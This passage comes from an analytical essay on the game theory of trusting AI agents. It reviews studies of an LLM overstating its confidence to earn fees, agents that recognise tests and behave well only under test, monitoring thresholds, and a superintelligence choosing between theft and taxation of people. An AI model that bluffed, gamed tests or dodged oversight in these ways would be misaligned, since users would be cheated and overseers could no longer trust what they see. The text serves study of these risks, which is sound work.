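The two-order example suggests why people might depart from the theory. Suppose a misaligned agent's gain from exploitation rises from 5 to 8. It still has to wait just often enough to bring *p* to two thirds, so its behaviour on the first order doesn't change. To keep it indifferent, the owner has to place the second order more often, with probability 0.75/*kd* instead of 0.6/*kd*. Few people would respond to a greater temptation by trusting more. The general pattern of good behaviour followed by betrayal therefore has better support than the exact probabilities.

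### The Confidence Game

An agent can also take advantage of a user by exaggerating how likely it is to succeed. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user with a series of tasks, such as features to add to a program. She can do each task herself with effort *e* and always succeed, or pay an AI agent a smaller fee *c* to try. Success is worth *r* to her. The agent collects its fee whether or not it succeeds.

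Doing the task herself is worth *r* − *e*. If the agent succeeds with probability *ρ*, delegating is worth *rρ* − *c*, so she should delegate when

*ρ* > 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*.

With *r* = 10, *e* = 6 and *c* = 2, the cut-off is 0.6.

Tasks are easy or hard, and only the agent knows which. In Arghal and colleagues' experiment, the agent succeeds on 85 percent of easy tasks and 15 percent of hard ones. Easy tasks make up 80 percent of the total for an able agent and only 20 percent for a less able one. Before the user decides, the agent reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports the truth, while a strategic agent reports whatever earns it the most fees over two rounds. The user knows neither how able the agent is nor whether it is honest.

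Compared with doing the work herself, she gains 2.5 by delegating an easy task and loses 4.5 by delegating a hard one. The odds that a task is easy must therefore be at least 4.5/2.5, or 1.8 to 1. What matters is whether a high report gives her those odds when every strategic agent reports high. Arghal and colleagues call the odds in that case the trust index. If she thinks a task is easy with probability *a* and the agent is honest with probability *h*, the index is

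*a* / [(1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)].

Suppose two users both think that able and less able agents are equally common, so *a* is 0.5. The first user puts *h* at 0.5. Of every 100 tasks, she expects high reports on the 50 easy ones and 25 of the hard ones, which gives an index of 2. High reports lead to success 62 percent of the time, so she delegates. The second user puts *h* at 0.3. She expects high reports on the 50 easy tasks and 35 of the hard ones, which gives an index of 1.43 and a success rate of 56 percent, so she does the work herself.

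In the last round, play falls into one of four regimes:

| Regime | When it can occur | What the user does | What a strategic agent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Index below 1.8 | Never delegates | Anything, since no fee depends on it |
| Boundary | Index exactly 1.8 | Delegates after a high report with any probability | High |
| Conditional trust | Index of 1.8 or more | Delegates only after a high report | High |
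| Blind trust | The agent is probably able and not too likely to be honest | Delegates whatever the report | A mixture that makes low reports a poor sign of a hard task |

Blind trust is possible when an average task is worth delegating, which requires *a* to be at least 0.64. It also requires enough strategic agents, because honest agents send low reports only on hard tasks, and a user who expected honesty would take those reports seriously. The boundary matters because an agent's behavior in the first round can bring the user's beliefs exactly to it.

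### Why strategic agents don't report honestly

If the user expected strategic agents to report honestly, every one of them would prefer to bluff, which means reporting high on a hard task. She would take a high report to mean an easy task, and since agents fail 15 percent of easy tasks, she would put any failure down to bad luck. An agent with a hard task could then report high, collect the fee and lose no trust when it failed. An honest low report would earn nothing and would suggest that the agent was less able. In the last round the agent has even less reason to be honest, because it has no later fee to protect.

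Arghal and colleagues conclude that honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium in either round. Their first-round result assumes that players will not settle on a last-round equilibrium if another would be better for both. Without that assumption, honest reporting can be a first-round equilibrium, but only when both reports earn the agent the same over the two rounds.

How often a strategic agent bluffs in the first round depends on whether the user would still trust it after a failure. Let *kd* again be the weight of the later round relative to the current one. If one failure would end her trust, an agent that bluffs on a hard task earns the current fee but keeps the later fee only if it succeeds. An agent that gives a low report loses the current fee and can at best secure the later one. Bluffing on every hard task is then the only equilibrium when the current fee is greater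 than 0.85*kd* times that fee, which is true when *kd* is below about 1.18. So in this case, an agent that gives the later round no more weight than the current one always bluffs on hard tasks. A larger *kd* could mean that the second round stands for many later ones.

The formulas in *The Confidence Game* give these rates when the user delegates only after high reports and thinks able and less able agents are equally common:

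| Probability that the agent is honest | Trust index | Trust survives a failure if strategic agents always bluff | Hard tasks bluffed, *kd* below 1.18 | Hard tasks bluffed, *kd* above 1.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | No | 100% | 65% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | No | 100% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 5 | No | 100% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 10 | Yes | 100% | 100% |

As the user's confidence in the agent's honesty rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the agent bluffs more, because she more readily blames a failure on bad luck. At 0.9 she would forgive a failure even if all strategic agents bluffed, so the agent has no reason not to bluff, however patient it is. The bluffing rate is also high at 0.5, where the user is close to distrust and a low report could make her distrust the agent by suggesting a lack of ability. A low report keeps her trust only if strategic agents bluff so often that most low reports come from honest agents.

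For a small set of beliefs, the user would also stop trusting the agent after a high report even if it succeeded. These are beliefs that the agent is very probably honest but almost certainly less able. The only equilibrium is then full inflation if *kd* is below 1 and partial inflation if *kd* is above 1.

Making a patient agent even more patient doesn't make it more honest. At *h* = 0.7, raising *kd* from 2 to 4 leaves the bluffing rate at 33 percent but raises the probability that the user forgives a failure from 41 to 71 percent. This is because, as in the two-order example, each side's probability has to keep the other side indifferent. The lending experiments give reason to doubt that real users would behave this way.

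### Reporting too little confidence

A strategic agent might also report low confidence on an easy task. It would normally just lose the fee, and could benefit only if the user treats a low report as at least as strong a sign of an easy task as a high one. Arghal and colleagues prove that this requires the user to put the probability that the agent is honest below one half, because honest agents always report high confidence on easy tasks.

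In such an equilibrium, a strategic agent reports low on every easy task and high on some hard ones. In one example, which uses different success rates, the user believes there is a 0.15 probability that the agent is honest. She delegates after a low report five times in six and never after a high one. A strategic agent reports high on about 30 percent of hard tasks. The user does those tasks herself, so she never sees the agent fail at them. The proof shows that such equilibria exist, but not that anyone would reach one. It is hard to see how users would start treating low confidence as a recommendation.

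### Leaving also stops the learning

The user sees whether the agent can do a task only if she delegates it. Doing the work herself protects her from a failure but gives her no outcome to learn from. The user who puts *h* at 0.3 may therefore keep rejecting an agent that is both honest and able. She still sees its reports, but they are weak evidence, because a strategic agent that isn't earning any fees loses nothing by imitating an honest one.

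Arghal and colleagues assume that the user considers only the current task. If she looked ahead, she might delegate once to test the agent. Doing so after a high report would leave this user 0.38 worse off on average than doing the task herself. If strategic agents always report high, the trial has a 56 percent chance of success, and a success would raise the expected success rate after the next high report to 64 percent. Delegating would then be worth 0.40 more to her than doing the task herself. Even allowing for the chance that the trial fails, the expected gains would make up for the initial loss after about two more tasks. A short-sighted user never runs this trial, so the model probably overestimates how long a good agent would go unused.

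Exit can also protect an agent's reputation. A strategic agent that reports low on a hard task loses a fee but avoids a visible failure, which is one reason a patient agent doesn't bluff every time. The effect on users can be worse in other settings. Arghal and colleagues describe a 2003 model by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki in which customers learn about a mechanic only by hiring him, and his wish to look good can lead them to stop hiring him altogether.

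### A language model as the agent

To see whether a language model would bluff, Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, in the agent's role and used a mathematical rule in place of a human user. In the prompt, they told the model its true chance of success, 85 or 15 percent, so it could not be overconfident by mistake. They also described it as a strategic, highly able agent whose reports need not match the truth, and told it to maximise its fees over two rounds. The model had to estimate what it would earn from each report before choosing one. The experiment covered 25 combinations of user beliefs and four weights on the current round, with 20 trials of each kind of task in every setting, for a total of 4,000.

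The model claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98 percent of the easy ones. In theory, with the heaviest weight on the current round, a strategic agent should always bluff if the user is willing to trust it, but the model bluffed only 72 percent of the time. It also bluffed more at that weight than at lower ones when a single failure could not have lost it the user's trust, although the weight should make no difference in that case.

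The model's low estimates explain much of the gap. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at 68 percent on average. When its next fee was also certain, it expected to earn only 44 percent of that fee. It chose the report its estimates favoured 95 percent of the time when they favoured one. A model that followed the same instructions but predicted the user's behaviour more accurately would presumably bluff more.

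The rate also varied across five wordings of the prompt, from 56 percent in the main experiment to 86 percent in another version. So the finding that this model will bluff for fees is fairly secure, but how often it does so depends on the wording.

A further test used real mathematics questions and didn't tell the model its chance of success. The model answered each question once in the ordinary way and once inside the game, for 1,088 pairs of answers. In the game, its average confidence rose from 82 to 86 percent while its accuracy fell from 73 to 67 percent, so its overconfidence grew from about 10 points to 19. Most of that increase came from the fall in accuracy, which Arghal and colleagues could not explain, so the increase may have little to do with bluffing. Confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, which is a clearer sign of distortion. The average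 gap in confidence between them halved, from 29 points to 14.

### What a distorted report costs

The user who puts *h* at 0.3 would gain an average of 1.25 per task if every agent were honest, because she would delegate only the easy half of her tasks. If she is right about the mix of agents, strategic agents always bluff, and she takes the reports at face value, she loses an average of 0.325 per task. If she knows how strategic agents report, she can avoid this loss by leaving and doing every task herself, which gives her 0. She still can't recover the 1.25, because the reports no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones well enough.

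Arghal and colleagues make the same calculation for the language model's measured behaviour. A user who takes its reports at face value loses 68 percent of what she would gain by delegating to honest agents. Even a sophisticated user, who knows how the agent reports and how common each type is, still suffers 71 percent of that loss, or about 48 percent of the possible gain. These figures depend partly on assumptions, because the experiment measured only first-round reports from an able agent. The calculation assumes that strategic agents always bluff in the second round and that less able agents report as the able one did. A smaller test suggested that less able agents bluff about 11 points less.

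A sophisticated user is never worse off than she would be without AI, because she can always do the work herself. A trusting user has the same option but doesn't know when to use it. If every agent is strategic, she is worse off than with no AI unless at least 64 percent of them are able. Even when all of them are able, she loses 36 percent of the gains from delegation. But once more than 73 percent of the strategic agents are able, she does better than a suspicious user who knows how they report but underestimates their ability, because the suspicious user turns down good work.

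### How much depends on the set-up

Arghal and colleagues use the second round to stand for everything that comes later, which is reasonable for weighing a fee now against trust later. But two rounds leave little time to build a record. An able agent that always bluffs succeeds on 71 percent of its high reports, compared with 85 percent for an honest one. From outcomes alone, it would take about 55 delegated tasks on average to raise the odds of honesty over bluffing 20-fold. Bluffing would show up sooner in the reports themselves, because an honest, able agent has only about a 1 percent chance of sending 20 high reports in a row. A strategic agent would have to admit that some tasks are hard to avoid suspicion, so it would probably inflate its reports less over a long relationship than in the two-round game.

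The language model bluffed under instructions to maximise fees, so the experiment doesn't show that it would bluff without them. Arghal and colleagues argue that nobody has to give an AI this objective on purpose, since training on user feedback has led models to flatter and manipulate people. That makes it plausible that an AI could have the objective, but their experiment doesn't address how strongly it influences any commercial system.

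The incentive to bluff also depends on how the agent earns money. A developer that charges a flat subscription gains nothing from one more delegated task, though it still wants the user to renew. If the user paid the fee of 2 only for success, a bluff on a hard task would earn 0.3 on average instead of 2, so the agent would still gain by bluffing in the last round. Adding a charge of more than about 0.35 for each failure would make the bluff unprofitable even in that round, and the agent would still have good reason to report high on easy tasks.

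## Testing, simulating or watching the AI

The user in the confidence game finds out whether an agent can do a task only by paying it to try. If the agent is software, someone with a copy can instead test it on a mock order before trusting it with a real one. These tests take time and money, so the user has to decide how often to run them, and the agent's best choice depends on how often she does.

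### Paying to see the agent's choice

Suppose the shop owner faces the agent from the original trust game, where the agent gets 5 from exploiting her and 2 from cooperating. The developer gets the same payoffs as the agent and fixes what the agent will do before the shop owner decides whether to trust it. She can first simulate the agent, at a cost *c*, by running a copy that shows her exactly what the agent will do. She then trusts the agent if the copy cooperates and exits if the copy exploits her.

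| | Agent cooperates | Agent exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Trust without checking | (2, 2) | (−4, 5) |
| Simulate first | (2 − *c*, 2) | (−*c*, 0) |

Cooperation can't be certain in equilibrium. If it were, the human would learn nothing from a simulation and would save *c* by trusting the agent blindly. But an agent that expects blind trust does better by exploiting her. Cooperation therefore requires a mixed equilibrium, in which each side randomizes with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between the options it uses.

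Let *x* be the probability that the agent cooperates. Trusting it blindly is worth 2*x* − 4(1 − *x*), or 6*x* − 4, to the owner. Simulating is worth 2*x* − *c*, because she gets 2 when the agent cooperates, 0 when it doesn't, and pays *c* either way. The two are equal when 4*x* = 4 − *c*, so

*x* = 1 − *c*/4.

Let *s* be the probability that she simulates, and suppose she trusts blindly the rest of the time. The agent gets 2 from cooperating whether or not she simulates. It gets 5 from exploiting her if she doesn't simulate and 0 if she does, or 5(1 − *s*) on average. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = 0.6.

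Her average payoff is 2*x* − *c*, which is 2 − 1.5*c*. If simulating costs 0.4, the agent cooperates 90 percent of the time, and the average payoffs are 1.4 for her and 2 for the agent, compared with 0 for both when she can't simulate. Of every 100 orders, 90 go well, she catches the agent in 6, and it exploits her in 4. Her payoff is 0.6 less than the 2 she would get from an agent that was sure to cooperate. Of this difference, 0.24 comes from the cost of simulating, 0.16 from losses on the 4 bad orders, and 0.2 from the gains she misses when the agent doesn't cooperate.

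Lowering the cost of simulation makes the agent cooperate more often. At a cost of 0.1, it cooperates 97.5 percent of the time. She doesn't simulate more often, because *s* depends only on the agent's payoffs. The agent also cooperates more often when she has more to lose, since she is then less willing to trust blindly. If she could lose 20 instead of 4, the agent would cooperate 98 percent of the time at a cost of 0.4. A larger temptation for the agent changes only her behaviour. If exploiting her were worth 20 to the agent, she would have to simulate 90 percent of the time.

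The old outcome also remains an equilibrium. If she is sure the agent will exploit her, simulating it would only lower her payoff by *c*, so she exits, and the agent loses nothing by being set to exploit her. When *c* is above 4/3, simulating is never worthwhile and this is the only outcome.

She would do better if she could commit in advance to how often she simulates the agent. If she committed to slightly more than 60 percent of the time, the agent would always cooperate, and if each simulation reduced her payoff by 0.4, she would get about 1.76 on average instead of 1.4. But once the agent was sure to cooperate, she would gain 0.4 every time she skipped a simulation, so she might need to hand the job to an outside tester whom she couldn't call off.

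### Where simulation helps and where it hurts

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which Alice can let an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 of savings. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it exploits her, Bobble takes $150,000, which includes all her savings. She can hire a programmer for $7,000 to simulate the AI. In the mixed equilibrium, she simulates the AI five times in six, and it exploits her 7 percent of the time. On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

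A similar result holds for generalised trust games, in which both players would gain if the second could commit in advance to a single action. With minor exceptions, cheap enough simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than any the game had before. Simulation partly replaces the commitment that the shop's agent couldn't make just by promising to behave.

In other games, being open to simulation can give a player too much power. In one example, without simulation, the player who can simulate gets 2 and the other gets 1. Free simulation adds an equilibrium in which the other player takes a stubborn position, knowing that the simulator will see it and give way, so the simulator gets 1 and the other player gets 2. Simulation can also hurt both sides when one of them needs to keep a secret. Suppose two people would each gain 100 from a joint business, but one has to protect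 the profits with a password. If the other could learn the password through simulation, they would steal the money, so the business never starts.

The method also requires the simulated agent to be the one that later does the work. A developer could supply false code or change the code after the simulation. An honest developer may refuse to share the real code because it contains trade secrets.

### Seeing only the probabilities

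An agent might use an unpredictable random number to decide what to do. The owner could then learn from a simulation that the agent cooperates 80 percent of the time, but not what it will do with her order. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, find that this kind of simulation is useless in the plain trust game, however little effort it takes.

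Suppose the developer plans to supply an agent that always cooperates. If the developer lowers its cooperation rate to 99 percent, an owner who simulates it will still trust it, so the developer gains from the change. The same reasoning applies down to a rate of two thirds, where trusting the agent is worth 0 to her. When she decides whether to trust the agent, she has already paid for the simulation and can't get the money back by exiting. At two thirds, the developer gets an average of 3 when she trusts the agent, compared with 2 if it always cooperated.

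The owner can foresee this. Simulating would bring her 0 minus the cost of simulation, so she never does it. Without simulation, the agent exploits anyone who trusts it, so she exits and both sides get 0 again. The developer couldn't hide a little exploitation in this way when simulation revealed the agent's actual choice, because the owner would exit whenever the simulated copy exploited her.

### Choosing how much to trust

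Simulation can work again if the owner has a good alternative to full trust. Suppose she can tell her bank to block payments to unfamiliar suppliers. She gains 1.5 if the agent cooperates and loses 1 if it exploits her. These are the same payoffs as when she restricted the agent to suppliers she knew, but now it can't tell that the block is there.

| | Agent cooperates | Agent exploits |
|---|---|---|
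| Full trust | (2, 2) | (−4, 5) |
| Partial trust | (1.5, 0.5) | (−1, 1) |
| Exit | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

If she finds that the agent cooperates two thirds of the time, she now chooses partial trust, which is worth 0.67 to her, while full trust is worth nothing. The developer would much prefer full trust. To get it, the developer needs the agent to cooperate at least six times in seven (about 86 percent). At that rate, full and partial trust are both worth 1.14 to her, so running a simulation can be worthwhile for her.

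Some cheating remains, for the same reason as before. In equilibrium, the developer supplies the 86 percent agent with probability 1 − *c* and an agent that always exploits the owner with probability *c*. The owner simulates 15 percent of the time and otherwise gives partial trust without checking. If a simulation costs 0.1, the payoffs are about (0.93, 0.85). Both sides do better than (0, 0), but worse than the (1.85, 2) they would get if the owner could see the agent's actual choice.

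The table is an example of a generalised partial-trust game, in which the AI can cooperate or exploit, and the human can exit or choose among levels of trust. At every level, cooperation leaves both players better off than exit, while exploitation leaves the human worse off than exit and gives the AI more than cooperating would. More trust raises what both gain from cooperation, what the human can lose, and what the AI can take. A technical condition also prevents the human from changing the AI's payoff without changing her own.

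Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that simulation then adds an equilibrium that is better for both players, if its cost is low enough and two conditions hold. Some lower level of trust must offer the human a better ratio of gain to loss than full trust does, and the AI must gain enough from cooperating under full trust. In the table, the ratio is 1.5 to 1 for partial trust and 1 to 2 for full trust. Simply halving the order would leave the ratio at 1 to 2, so it wouldn't meet the first condition.

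The block also has to be hidden from the agent. Otherwise, the developer could have the agent cooperate 40 percent of the time under partial trust and two thirds of the time under full trust. Both kinds of trust would then be worth 0 to the owner, and she would have no reason to simulate. Simulation fails in the plain trust game because the agent always knows that she has trusted it. An owner who relies on a secret safeguard therefore has reason to worry about the agent finding it.

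### Tests that look like real work

Simulation in these models is perfect, but a real test shows only what an agent did on one occasion. Chen and colleagues study what a person can learn from a series of tests when the agent can't distinguish them from real use. The agent has imperfect recall, meaning it doesn't remember earlier rounds. This assumption fits an AI system better than an employee, because a tester can start fresh copies of the system from the same state as often as she likes.

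Suppose the owner gives the agent *N* mock orders and uses it for a real one only if it cooperates on all of them. The agent would like to cooperate in the tests and exploit her afterwards. But since every round looks the same to it, it can only choose one probability *x* of cooperating, which applies in all of them. It passes the tests with probability *xᴺ* and then gets 2*x* + 5(1 − *x*) on average from the real order, so its expected payoff is

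*xᴺ*(5 − 3*x*).

With one test, this is highest when *x* is 5/6. With two or more, it is highest when *x* is 1, so even a misaligned agent always cooperates. The tests have to be free or nearly free, because otherwise an owner who was sure the agent would cooperate would be tempted to skip them.

Chen and colleagues focus on a worse agent that would rather go unused than do real work honestly. Suppose it gets −1 from cooperating on a real order, 3 from exploiting the owner and 0 if she never uses it. By their formula, with *N* tests it cooperates with probability 0.75*N*/(*N* + 1). With one test, it therefore has a 37.5 percent chance of cooperating and passing. With ten tests, it cooperates 68 percent of the time in each but has only about a 2 percent chance of passing them all. Adding tests makes it more likely to cooperate in each one but also more likely to fail at least one, which they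 call the screening effect.

The agent never cooperates more than 75 percent of the time, because real use would then have negative value for it. The owner needs it to cooperate only two thirds of the time. If she committed to using any agent that passed just under 75 percent of a very long series of tests, a misaligned one would cooperate at about that rate, and each real order would be worth nearly 0.5 to her. Without a binding commitment, she can do no better than she would by rejecting every misaligned agent. If she preferred to use the agent whatever the results, it would have no reason to cooperate.

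Running a random number of tests could also prevent an agent from knowing whether an order is real, even if it remembered earlier tests. But Chen and colleagues show that this, too, depends on commitment. If there is a maximum number of tests, a misaligned agent that has been through them all knows that the next order is real and exploits the human. She foresees this and has learned nothing new from the tests, so she will use the agent at that point only if she already thought it was probably aligned.

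### Models that recognise tests

If the agent can always tell a test from real use, it cooperates in every test and exploits the owner afterwards, so a perfect test record is no evidence that it will cooperate in real use. Behaving differently in tests doesn't take much intelligence. Software in some Volkswagen diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced the engines' emissions during them.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an ordinary safety argument depends on the assumption that an AI behaves the same way in tests and in use. In its example, a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its coding assistant is misaligned, and that a misaligned one would write insecure code in 1 percent of tasks. Under that assumption, if the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls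 below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant recognised 99 percent of the tests and behaved well in those, it would have a 90 percent chance of passing all 1,000, and the company's estimate should fall only to about 47.5 percent.

Current models can often recognise tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined internally represent the difference between tests and real use.

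Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test, not whether recognising it changes their behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether it does. One study it covers found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

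Testing can still work if agents can't perfectly tell tests from real use. Chen and colleagues prove that a person who commits to using only agents that pass every test can screen out nearly all misaligned ones with enough tests, provided that any clue an agent might see in real use also appears regularly in the tests. Recognition scores of 0.76 to 0.89 suggest that tests and ordinary use still overlap considerably. But a misaligned agent could evade screening with just one reliable clue that testers can't reproduce. For example, it could behave well until a large payment had visibly reached a supplier's account.

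The tester also has to be able to judge the results. This is easy if the task is to prove a theorem and much harder if it is to run a business for a year. Many of the jobs people would most like to hand over are probably hard to judge.

### Watching the robot at work

A supervisor can instead watch the real task and stop it if something goes wrong. *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2019) models a robot that has to bring an employee a cup of coffee and a parcel. It can make two trips, which is safe, or carry both on one tray, which is quicker but might ruin the parcel. The robot may have other jobs to do, and it doesn't know whether this supervisor objects to the single tray, so it could choose the riskier option without being malicious.

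The supervisor can check the plan beforehand, watch the delivery, or do neither. For one who does object, the payoffs are as follows, with hers first:

| | Two trips | One tray |
|---|---|---|
| Don't look | (0, −17.80) | (−20, −13.54) |
| Check the plan | (−0.95, −17.80) | (−1.84, −23.54) |
| Watch the delivery | (−8, −17.80) | (−9.50, −26.54) |

The robot saves 4.26 by using one tray if the supervisor never looks, but it makes two trips if she always looks, and then she would do better not to look. Unlike the simulation game, this one has no equilibrium in which each side always makes the same choice. Zahedi and colleagues reject the mixed equilibrium because the robot would sometimes choose the unsafe plan. Instead, they look for the least monitoring that makes two trips the robot's best choice every time, and call this threshold the trust boundary. This is the same idea as committing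 to simulate the shop's agent slightly more than 60 percent of the time, and it also works only if the supervisor keeps looking once the robot is making two trips.

If she only watches deliveries, one tray costs the robot 13.54 plus 13 times the probability that she is watching. This exceeds 17.80 when the probability is above about 33 percent. If she only checks plans, she has to check about 43 percent of the time, but her average cost falls from 2.6 to 0.4 because reading a plan is much quicker than watching a delivery. Plan checks work only if the robot always carries out the plan it shows her, which Zahedi and colleagues assume.

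These figures also assume that the robot knows she would object. If, as in the story, it thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that she would, being watched deters it half as much. She would then have to watch about 66 percent of deliveries or check about 85 percent of plans. A supervisor can therefore save herself a lot of work by telling the robot clearly what she won't accept.

Zahedi and colleagues tested how well people judge how much monitoring a robot needs. They asked 32 engineering graduate students to divide an hour between monitoring the robot and grading exam papers for pay. The best choice was to monitor for 19.6 minutes. In the first of five trials, 18 students monitored for much longer than that and five were close to it. The other nine monitored too little, so the robot took the risky plan and they lost money. With feedback, the students stopped making the most extreme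 choices, but even in the last trial their choices differed significantly from the best one. Fifteen students with high average earnings kept trying less monitoring, which sometimes led to large losses.

Some of the extra monitoring may have been sensible. A few unnecessary minutes cost a student a little grading money, far less than the student could lose if monitoring a few minutes too little changed the robot's plan. Anyone unsure how much monitoring is enough has good reason to leave a wide margin.

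In a second experiment, 26 students played seven rounds in which they could stop watching the robot at any step and earn money by labelling images. Zahedi and colleagues told half of them that watching 10 of the safe plan's 29 steps was enough to keep the robot safe. These students stayed closer to 10 steps than the others did. In the last round, only the students without advice still differed significantly from the best choice, though with 13 people in each group a small difference would be easy to miss. The advice was correct because the experimenters controlled the robot. A real supervisor would first have to find out what the robot gains from the risky plan and what it loses by being stopped.

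## Deterring an AI far stronger than people

Watching a robot keeps it to the safe plan only if the supervisor can stop it when it deviates. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task, might be able to keep anyone from stopping it. It could also take what people own without waiting for them to trust it. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks what would restrain such an AI if it gave no weight to human welfare. A Marginal Revolution post, *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), recommended the paper's first version as a serious model in a debate that had produced few.

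In Thompson's example, the AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which it can either buy or steal from people. Thompson considers four cases, and people have a different defence in each.

### Punishing theft

In the first case, governments can still punish the AI, for example by fining it, capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI moves first. With the running example's payoffs for cooperation and exploitation, the game might look like this:

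```
AI
 ├── trade ──────────────────────── (2, 2)
 └── steal ─── Humans
                ├── punish ──────── (−3, −1)
                └── do nothing ──── (−4, 5)
```

People would rather have −3 than −4, so they punish a theft. The AI can therefore expect −1 from stealing and 2 from trading, so it trades. If punishing the AI left people with −6, they would put up with the theft, and the AI would steal. Thompson assumes only that the AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft. The AI then trades if people lose less by punishing a theft than by putting up with it, and steals if they lose more.

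This is nearly the same game as the one in which the shop owner could cancel a bad order, but it lacks her first move, which was choosing whether to use the agent at all. The owners of the zinc don't get that choice, because they already have something the AI wants.

If people lost only 2 from a theft and would lose 3 by punishing it, punishment would not be worthwhile, so the AI could take a great deal through small thefts. Thompson compares this to the way societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would be too expensive. Tolerating a single small theft is sensible, but against a long series, people might do better to punish the early ones at a loss, like the chain store that fights its first competitors to deter the rest.

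### Fleeing to a rival

In the second case, the AI is too strong for anyone to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. People can respond to theft by moving part of their zinc production to a rival's area. The game now repeats, and in each round the AI can trade, steal everything, or skim, which means taking little enough that people stay.

Suppose the AI gets 10 from stealing, 6 from skimming, 4 a round after people have fled, and 2 from trading. People like trade best. They would rather stay with an AI that skims than flee, but they would rather flee than stay with one that steals everything. Thompson assumes that they leave for good after the first full theft. The AI's choice then depends on the same threshold as the shop agent's when the owner could leave between orders. It skims if its discount factor is at least

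(*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*) = (10 − 6)/(10 − 4) = 2/3,

where *S* is what it gets from stealing, *T* what it gets from skimming, and *s* what it gets in each round after people have fled. It never trades, because skimming always brings it more. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs hold on to people by taking less from them.

### Taxing people who can't leave

In the third case, the AI has no rivals or they collude with it, so people can't leave or make any other move. The AI can still lose by taking everything, because people who have lost all their zinc have less reason to produce more. Suppose again that taking everything gets it 10 in the first round and 4 in each later round, and that a tax of 6 per round leaves people enough to keep producing. The AI then prefers the tax if its discount factor is at least 2/3.

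So the second and third cases put exactly the same condition on the AI. In both, it holds back because theft would reduce its later takings, and it makes no difference to the AI whether the zinc is missing because people have moved or because they have stopped mining. Exit mainly changes what happens to people when the AI is impatient. Suppose they lose 6 a round to skimming or tax, 10 to theft, and 8 under a rival:

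| | AI's discount factor at least 2/3 | AI's discount factor below 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| People can flee | They lose 6 every round | They lose 10 once, then 8 a round |
| People can't flee | They lose 6 every round | They lose 10 every round |

Exit can still affect the AI's restraint by changing the payoffs that set the threshold. If so many people would flee after a theft that the AI could take only 1 in each later round, a discount factor of 4/9 would be enough to prevent the theft. A generous rival can make restraint harder to sustain. If the AI had to limit itself to 5 a round to keep people from moving to the rival, people would keep more under a patient AI, but the AI would need a discount factor of 5/6 to hold back.

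The argument for taxation comes from Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Under anarchy, "roving bandits" compete to steal whatever they find, so people have little reason to produce anything. A "stationary bandit" who controls an area does better by replacing theft with taxes. He also provides peace and other public goods because he has an "encompassing interest" in the area, meaning that he gains when it prospers.

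Thompson suggests that an AI with such an interest might even bind itself to a fixed tax or a cap on its share, if people would then produce enough extra zinc to make up for the limit. By the same reasoning, an AI that enslaved people would give them food, health care and education as long as this raised what it could extract in the long run. An AI could therefore avoid full theft and still bring about outcomes that most people would call catastrophic.

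Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. A paperclip-maximising AI fits the assumption better than Stalin did. But besides zinc, it might want security against people, who, having built one superintelligence, could build another with different goals. An AI that expected this might keep people poor and few in number, even if that meant less zinc.

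### How patient a superintelligence would be

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself. But the discount factor also depends on the chance that the AI will still be in control next round. Olson argues that an autocrat who expects to lose power soon gains most by confiscating any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield before then. If an AI would otherwise have a discount factor of 0.9, a 30 percent chance of losing its territory each round reduces this to 0.63, which is below the threshold in the example. The rivals that give people somewhere to flee may also be trying to take the AI's territory, so adding rivals could lead to more theft.

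Impatient AIs are safer than patient ones in Saklakov's model of the off switch, because they would not give up a round's reward to remove the switch, but they are more dangerous in Thompson's second and third cases. A developer might make AIs short-sighted so that they don't resist shutdown. If one later became too strong to shut down, its short-sightedness would have removed its main reason to spare people.

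### Producing nothing worth stealing

In the fourth case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims on the same zinc. It has no later takings to protect. People move first and decide whether to produce a surplus or only enough to live on. The AI can then steal, ignore them or trade. If people have no surplus, trade means that the AI pays in advance and they deliver later. With *d* as the AI's discount factor for the time until delivery, the payoffs might be:

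| | AI steals | AI ignores people | AI trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| People produce a surplus | (−4, 10) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| People produce only for subsistence | (−1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | (2, 2*d*) |

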